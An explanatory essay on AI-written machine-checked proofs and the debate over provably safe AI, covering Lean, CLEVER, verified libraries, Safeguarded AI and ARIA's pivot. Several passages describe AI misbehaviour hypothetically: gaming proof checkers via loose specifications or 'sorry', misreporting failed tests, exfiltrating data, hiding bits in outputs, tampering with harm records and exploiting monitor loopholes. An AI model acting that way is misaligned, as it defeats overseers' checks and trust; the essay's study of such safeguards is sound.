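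MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, provides prospective evidence for a more cautious arrangement. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Among the first 80,000 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group. The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

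The trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it is reassuring that the lighter workload didn't lead to a clear rise in missed cancers.

MASAI's score measured the risk of cancer, not the system's uncertainty about its own answer. Radiologists also saw the places the AI had marked as suspicious, so the trial can't separate the benefit of using the score to decide how many radiologists read each scan from the benefit of the marks. At least one radiologist read each scan in MASAI, whereas CoDoC would let the AI model decide many cases alone.

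## Machine-checked proofs about software and answers that AI produces

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every scan because no program could confirm that the AI system was right. For computer code, a program can often do this checking. Without verifying the language model itself, a developer can ask it for both a piece of code and a proof that the code meets a specification. The developer then runs a proof checker and uses the code only if the proof passes.

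### An untrusted author and a small checker

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. A model might write insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first number and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof that the result is in order starts with the empty list, which is already in order. Inserting a number where it belongs keeps a sorted list in order, so lists of every length come out in order.

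The model writes these steps in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. If the model omits the case where the new number is larger than all the others, the checker rejects the proof. A proof that passes is valid even if the model guessed it or tried 10,000 faulty versions first.

The longest proofs are now far too long for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude and announced in November 2026. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day. A small program in Lean called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Programmers have written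 versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Agents can also build on each other's work without trusting each other. Anthropic had Claude agents rewrite the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that Lean could check. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that mapped how the theorem statements depended on one another. They used this map to choose what to prove next.

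Users still have to check proofs for shortcuts. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets people leave a gap in a proof to fill later, and Lean also lets them add axioms, which need no proof. A model could use either to "prove" anything, so users should reject proofs that contain "sorry" or unexpected axioms.

If the checker rejects a proof, the system can decline to deliver the code, which is a form of abstention that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The code may still be correct, because the model may have failed to prove it.

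### Why the specification needs a human reader

Suppose the developer's specification for the sorting function says only that the output must be in order:

for every position i, out[i] ≤ out[i+1].

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

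A hasty repair might require every value in the input to appear in the output, and no others. A function that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would still pass. The specification has to count:

for every value v, v appears as many times in the output as in the input.

Even the full specification doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every possible order of the list until it found the right one, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

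A model can exploit such a gap without being malicious. If its training rewards any proof that the checker accepts, the function that returns an empty list gets the same reward as a real sorting function and is easier to write.

Someone therefore has to compare the specification with what people want, because no proof can do this. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but someone reviewing a cryptographic protocol may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Claude made the review easier by producing a document that set the Lean statements beside their English meanings.

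Knowing what to prove can help a model find many more bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. In one method, the model tried to prove informally, without a checker, that the code was correct. It found 8 bugs when it had to work out which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Some of this gain probably came from the hint itself, since the rule was exactly the one that the bug broke. Ordinary code review by the same model also improved with the rule, from 11 bugs to 20.

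### Faulty specifications in CLEVER

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, tests whether a model can write specifications as well as code and proofs. The model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes code and proves that it meets the reference. In the benchmark's original tests, no system completed all of these steps for more than one problem.

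*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three coding agents, including Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents completed the sequence for up to 59 problems. They had newer models and better tools than the original systems, and their time limits were different.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with proving. In Claude Code's first run, it proved 59 of its specifications equivalent to the references. It reported that another 66 references were wrong and that 22 others differed from its own specifications because the English allowed two reasonable readings. It found mistakes in its own specifications in only ten cases, one of which also had a faulty reference, and ran out of time on four.

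After further runs and manual checks, Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The faulty specifications tended to be too loose, like the sorting specification that allows an empty list. The best agent wrote code and proved it correct for 92.3% of the problems with sound specifications.

Across all its runs, Claude Code wrote specifications rated valid for 159 of the 161 problems. This figure is less reliable than the others because Claude Code itself judged whether its specifications matched the English descriptions, although the researchers inspected its work.

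Requiring a proof of equivalence to a reference doesn't solve the problem either. Any two specifications that no program can meet are logically equivalent, so if the reference is impossible to meet, a model can pass this part of the test with another impossible specification. Software companies may review their specifications more carefully than benchmark creators do, but the companies' programs are much longer than CLEVER's.

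### The compiled code of 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, avoided much of the work of writing specifications by reusing existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of varied inputs to find any that cause a crash.

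Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that passes a string of bytes to the library. Claude turned 239 entry points into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code. Fuzzing could never test all these inputs, because there are about 10²⁴ that are exactly ten bytes long.

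The property is useful for security but weak in other respects, since a sorting library that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. For one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format.

The proofs cover compiled programs, made up of machine instructions for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But they don't apply to versions compiled for other processors, including the Intel-type and Arm processors in most laptops and phones. They also cover only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file.

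Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Rocq accepted. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions typically takes 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to make the method cheaper.

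Code with a bug can't be proved correct, so failed proof attempts revealed errors. Claude found hundreds that fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several, including a counter that could drop below zero and cause a program to write outside its memory while decompressing a file. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A third was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

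### Signal's cryptographic code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project aimed for a stronger property in a single library, libsignal, which the Signal messaging app uses. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the team proved that the library's encryption code doesn't crash and that it does what its specification requires. They worked on a version compiled for Arm processors, which most phones use, with a small amount of additional code around it.

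Agents running Gemini 4 Carbon first wrote a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, its memory and how Linux runs a program. People and agents then drafted specifications for the cryptography, and the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the specifications to the instructions in the compiled library.

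Before AI could write such proofs, people needed years to write them. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, and the verified C compiler CompCert took six, partly because both teams had to develop many of the methods themselves.

The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, which is about 65,000 lines if the figure covers all the Lean code. The researchers report that they spent most of their effort on specifications, and that once proofs become easy to produce, the hard question is what to prove.

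Developers can look for gaps in a specification by putting known bugs back into the code. If the buggy code can still be proved to meet the specification, the specification is missing a requirement. In the sorting example, a function changed to drop duplicates could still be proved to meet the weaker specifications. The test is less useful for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

The result covers the encryption code rather than the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption, the proof probably wouldn't reveal it. Security proofs in cryptography also normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, and nobody has proved that they are.

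### Bugs outside the proof

The trusted base of verified software includes everything the proof takes for granted, and bugs there can affect a program even when its proof is valid. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the code wouldn't look verified, then had a Claude agent attack it with fuzzers.

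In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but a 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1 and starts again from 0 after that. The agent made a ZIP file of only 156 bytes that claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime calculated

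(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which became 23. It reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a far larger amount into them.

The theorem about lean-zip was still true, because it describes mathematical functions and not the runtime that executes them. Similarly, a proof about a neural network in exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which used the size stated in a file without checking it and tried to reserve more memory than the computer had. Nobody had proved any theorems about that part of the program.

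Nine years of experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, show a similar pattern. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives an unusually precise account of what the library's proofs cover. Bhargavan helped create HACL* and works at Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography. The library has 245,000 lines of verified code, from which a tool generates the code that computers run, and 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect it to particular machines. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified connecting code.

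Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, had bugs in a substitute for a processor feature and in an unverified wrapper around code from HACL*. Bhargavan reports none in its verified code so far. Users of both libraries must also trust the verification tools, the compilers and the system libraries. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, since an attacker might otherwise work out the key from the timing. A compiler may rearrange the code so that the results stay correct but the timing depends on the key, and Cryspen doesn't prove that this hasn't happened.

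Some proofs cover a simplified model of a program instead of its code. Category Labs began modelling part of its blockchain software before programmers had written the code, so its first proof applied only to the model. The company found a mistake in the design within weeks of starting the model, and later proved that the main function in the finished code was equivalent to the model.

Checkers can have bugs too. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's bug search also found previously undisclosed flaws in the Rust compiler and in Linux's eBPF verifier, the checker that determines which add-on programs may run. Using a small checker with several independently written versions, like Lean's kernel, reduces this risk.

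### Checking a chatbot's answers against rules

Most questions to a chatbot have no formal specification, but some concern rules that a company has already written down. Suppose an employer gives parental leave to full-time staff who have worked there for at least 12 months. An engineer can write this as

entitled = full-time AND months ≥ 12.

An employee tells the company's chatbot that they have worked full-time for nine months and asks whether they can take leave. The chatbot says yes. A language model translates the exchange into three statements: full-time is true, months is 9 and entitled is true. A logic solver then shows that these contradict the rule, and the system can block or correct the answer.

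If another employee has worked there for 14 months but doesn't mention their hours, the rule allows either answer. The solver can show that "yes" doesn't follow from what the employee said, and the chatbot can ask whether they work full-time. This is more useful than a low confidence score because it identifies the missing fact.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots on its Bedrock platform. A customer supplies a policy document, and a language model turns it into logical rules that the customer can review and test. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own figure and a best case. If the service misjudged 1,000 of 100,000 answers (1%), a customer would need to know how many of those were false answers that the service had approved.

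The solver's logic is the most reliable part of such a system. The translation from ordinary language is less reliable because a language model does it. If an employee joined full-time nine months ago after five months of temporary work, the model has to choose between 9 and 14 months. The right choice depends on what the employer meant by "worked there", which the formula doesn't include. If the model chooses the wrong number, the solver could reach a wrong answer even though its logic is correct. The rules may also misstate the policy, and the solver doesn't check any part of the chatbot's reply that the rules don't cover.

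### What remains unknown about the model

A proof about a program covers that program and not the model that wrote it. A model could produce a hundred verified programs and then a faulty one, so each new program needs its own proof. The developer doesn't have to predict how often the model will fail, as long as the checker examines every program before anyone uses it.

The proof also doesn't cover anything else the model did while working. An agent could write a correct sorting function but delete an unrelated file along the way, or leave a failed test out of its report. Even the verified program may do more than its users expect. A specification that covers only the function's output may allow code that also sends a copy of the list to an outside address. To rule this out, the specification has to limit the program's other actions too.

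Another kind of proof establishes only which model produced an answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that gives users cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Without this proof, a provider could secretly switch to a cheaper model, and users might not notice. Safety evaluators could also use it to confirm that the public receives the model they tested. Knowing which model answered matters for calibration because a record of how often one model's confident answers were right doesn't apply to another model.

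FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Checking a reply to a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs took roughly 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as generating them normally. The developers used Lean to prove the protocol sound, though they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. A false answer would still pass the check if the right model produced it.

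## The argument over basing AI safety on proof

The proofs in the previous section are about programs, whose behaviour follows from their code and the machines that run them. Some researchers want similar guarantees about what an advanced AI system does in the world, such as a proof that it will never help anyone make a dangerous virus. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose AI system with such a guarantee, so the evidence consists of arguments on both sides and the record of one large research programme.

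### The case for proof

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement. Proofs are also easy to check, and one checker that can handle most of mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust propose code, designs or actions, and accept only those that come with a valid proof of safety.

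Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, in which a program comes with a proof that it follows certain rules. They want computer chips that will not run powerful programs without such a proof, and secure hardware in drones, laboratories and factories to check each action against formal rules. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under the plan, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

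They expect that the most powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks. In their view, networks are valuable for learning, but ordinary code can often apply what a network has learned just as efficiently. AI tools would extract the network's knowledge and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. The argument for "only" uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states. If one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate that property, and a capable enough AI may find it.

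This reasoning holds inside a formal model, but in practice people know only that they haven't found a proof. A safe system might have no proof short enough to write down. A violation can also exist but be too hard to find. Someone could open a lock with a 256-bit secret key by guessing the key, so nobody can prove that guessing will never work. But guessing the key would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average, far more than any computer could make. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that an attacker will defeat every system that lacks one.

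*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader family of approaches. It argues against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Testing also depends on the system behaving in use as it did when tested, which it may not do if it can recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

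### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI system's actions.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

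Suppose an AI system schedules the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model describes how current flows through the lines and how much demand could vary. The specification forbids any line from carrying more than its rated current. The verifier checks each proposed schedule, and the grid uses only those that pass. The scheduler can be a neural network that nobody understands. Without the world model, the verifier could check only the text of the schedule, which isn't enough because whether it is safe to send 40 megawatts along a certain line depends on the rest of the grid.

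Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the two ends of each scale and one level in between.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
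| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a limited time and report how much it has left unchecked. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of harm that is guaranteed to hold under the world model. An ordinary proof that harm is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 9 is enough for such proofs, because people can rely on a short proof checker instead of reading the proof.

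A guarantee could therefore be that the chance of overloading any line in the next hour is at most one in a million. This still depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for that. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. The chance that the system is safe in the real world is then at least

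(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.001%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must be approved again or switch to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier. But the risks from successive periods still add up, unless the operators use what they have observed to improve the model.

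### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to bound the risk of an action when nobody knows which model of the world is right. If several models fit the evidence equally well and one of them is right, averaging their estimates of harm may understate the risk, because the wrong models can outweigh the right one. The true risk can't exceed the highest estimate, because the right model's estimate is one of those being compared.

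Real theories are not equally plausible. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any evidence. Theories that predict the evidence well gain probability, and the updated figure is called the posterior. Suppose three theories about a proposed action remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
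| C | 5% | 60% |

The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.6%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate among the plausible theories. They rank theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With α = 10%, they would keep A and B, and the estimate would be 2%. Lowering α to 4% would also keep C and raise the estimate to 60%.

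The theorem gives a limit on α for any acceptable chance of failure, δ. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk, however long the system runs.

The proof resembles the fact that a player in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their stake by 100. Similarly, bad luck can make the true theory look implausible, but the chance that its posterior ever falls below a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%. If the posterior stays above δ times the prior, it also stays above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory then always passes the test for being kept. The highest estimate among the kept theories is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

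The bound assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers, with a prior above zero, and that the theories form a list, which can be infinite. The system must be able to calculate the posteriors and find the most pessimistic plausible theory. Someone must also define harm or supply data about it. The bound doesn't require successive observations to be independent, but a second theorem assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. Under that theorem, after enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm never underestimates the risk, but the theorem gives no figure for how much data is needed.

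A guarantee of this kind can make a system extremely cautious. If the true theory's prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. The system must then account for very implausible theories, and some of them may predict disaster from almost any action. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so users would have to guess a safe value for α.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. An agent takes up to 25 steps, picking one of ten actions at each. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 equally likely theories. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. In 10,000 games, a very small α led the safeguard to reject nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and explosions were common. With α in between, the safeguard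 did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this game the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.1%, and 95% confidence requires α below 0.005%.

The method also offers some protection against an AI system tampering with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the instruments record it. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the instruments work, so data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the system keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system has a reason to avoid tampering even once.

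A practical system would have to estimate the posteriors with a neural network, and the AI agent might find actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. The calibration experiments are least encouraging on this point, because networks tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and an agent looking for loopholes would produce many of them.

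### The DNA example

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

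Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

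Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly replies that a safety model can be imprecise if it errs on the side of caution. It has to include everything that could happen, but it may also include things that couldn't, as the bounds that verifiers calculate for neural networks do. For example, to rule out infection, scientists could compare every protein that the virus's genes code for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. They would only have to model a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

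This reply answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. It doesn't show that the smaller model is possible, because scientists would have to predict protein interactions without ever missing a dangerous pair. It also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as Dickson's example that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

Omohundro offered a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to specify, though the machine must also resist physical tampering. The guarantee is weaker, because it depends on the board's judgement of what is safe. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But their 2023 paper describes AI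 that would make no biological design unless it was "provably safe for humans", so Dickson had good reason to think they were proposing such a test.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give three general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the calculation with ε. Another is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might propose. The attacker's knowledge may also be spread through the weights of a network, in a form that nobody can check.

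The proponents' remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because outsiders can examine the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

### Whether the hard part has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used program for testing software and supports formal verification as one tool among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but the objection doesn't affect their plan because they propose to verify the system's outputs, with a gatekeeper between the model and the world.

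His more serious objection is to the three components. With a world model and a specification, he says, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong and why.

Later reviews support his view of how difficult this is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but notes that verifiable world models are still hard to build. A learned world model may also be unsafe to rely on even if it predicts well. Yu (2026) explains in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates can each lead to unsafe decisions.

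Specifications raise a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system may find harmful advice that the substitute doesn't cover.

Moving the problem can still make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. To verify that a program makes only legal moves, a checker needs the rules but doesn't have to understand the strategy. People can also read, criticise and reuse a world model, which they can't easily do with a network's weights.

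Ammann adds that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. It can list states to avoid, or require only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The simulated aircraft described earlier followed the second kind of rule by always keeping a safe braking plan available.

But Ammann also accepts that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people choose to do, or chatbots, because language is too open-ended. It suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

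Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments on Ammann's post that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had appeared less than a year earlier. The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI involve persuasion, open-ended text or unpredictable human choices. Ammann argues that verified software and power grids would make society less vulnerable to dangerous AI. That is a good reason to develop them, but they would not guarantee the behaviour of the AI itself.

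Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This is mistaken because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks for signs that the model has become inaccurate.

A system might also hide information in an output that passes every check. For example, if 1,024 sorting programs all met the specification, its choice among them could carry ten bits. Ammann suggests asking the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then choose only whether to give the answer, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for a sorted list, but most programming and design tasks have many acceptable solutions. For those, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

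### Missing measurements

Even a perfect model needs data on the current state of whatever it describes. Dickson notes that a team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people must infer from observations because they can't deduce them from physics alone.

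Ammann replies that a model can work with ranges instead of exact values. A grid operator doesn't need to know which kettles are on if total demand is sure to stay between two limits.

This reply answers the objection when uncertainty stays small, but not in unstable systems such as the balanced pole mentioned earlier, where small errors grow. Ammann accepts that the approach isn't suited to systems dominated by chaotic behaviour. The reply is therefore convincing for many engineered systems but much less so for predicting how a particular brain or body will respond.

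Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine is the one its proof describes, with no defects or hidden components. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. The system described in the previous section for proving which model produced a reply solves part of the problem for chatbots, but it requires a lot of computation. Somebody still has to establish that a physical machine's hardware is sound.

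### Whether proofs would arrive in time

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write the proofs, but they admit that a system may have to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into verified code. Some researchers think that would be too late. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having another AI system extract the knowledge from the network.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems but much less with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. Human experts have spent millions of hours on those problems, so he doubts that AI as capable as a human expert would solve them quickly. If only a superintelligence could solve them, the guarantees would not be available until after dangerous AI had been built.

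Ammann replied that AI assistants could soon draft models, suggest specifications and find counterexamples, while people checked the results. Ammann also noted that the best success rate on miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems for theorem provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

The AI-written proofs described in the previous section make this objection out of date for software. But in several of those projects, deciding what to prove still took most of the human effort, as Dickson had predicted. The researchers also had an advantage that biologists lack, because a processor's designers define exactly what each instruction does.

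### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple directed the programme from its launch in 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would also help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

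The programme had three technical areas. One would build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results to real problems. ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work to a single large team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set its target at levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale. ARIA at first wanted only sound bounds, but broadened the area to include estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing.

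In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, so a dedicated team would add little. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the area to the software tools.

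ARIA later also dropped a second round of funding for applications to physical systems, though existing projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers false.

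Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director and published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to build free tools that let large groups of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people check them, and it will apply these tools first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. A 2026 funding call sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

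The cancellation is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work, because ARIA stopped the machine-learning area before any team had tried to build one at full scale. It is stronger evidence against the programme's assumptions that the work would need specially trained AI and that powerful AI might stay behind gatekeepers. The second assumption matters more for safety, since a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally capable models without one. For the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on a worldwide hardware standard. Omohundro has since acknowledged that even models small enough to run on a phone may be able to cause harm.

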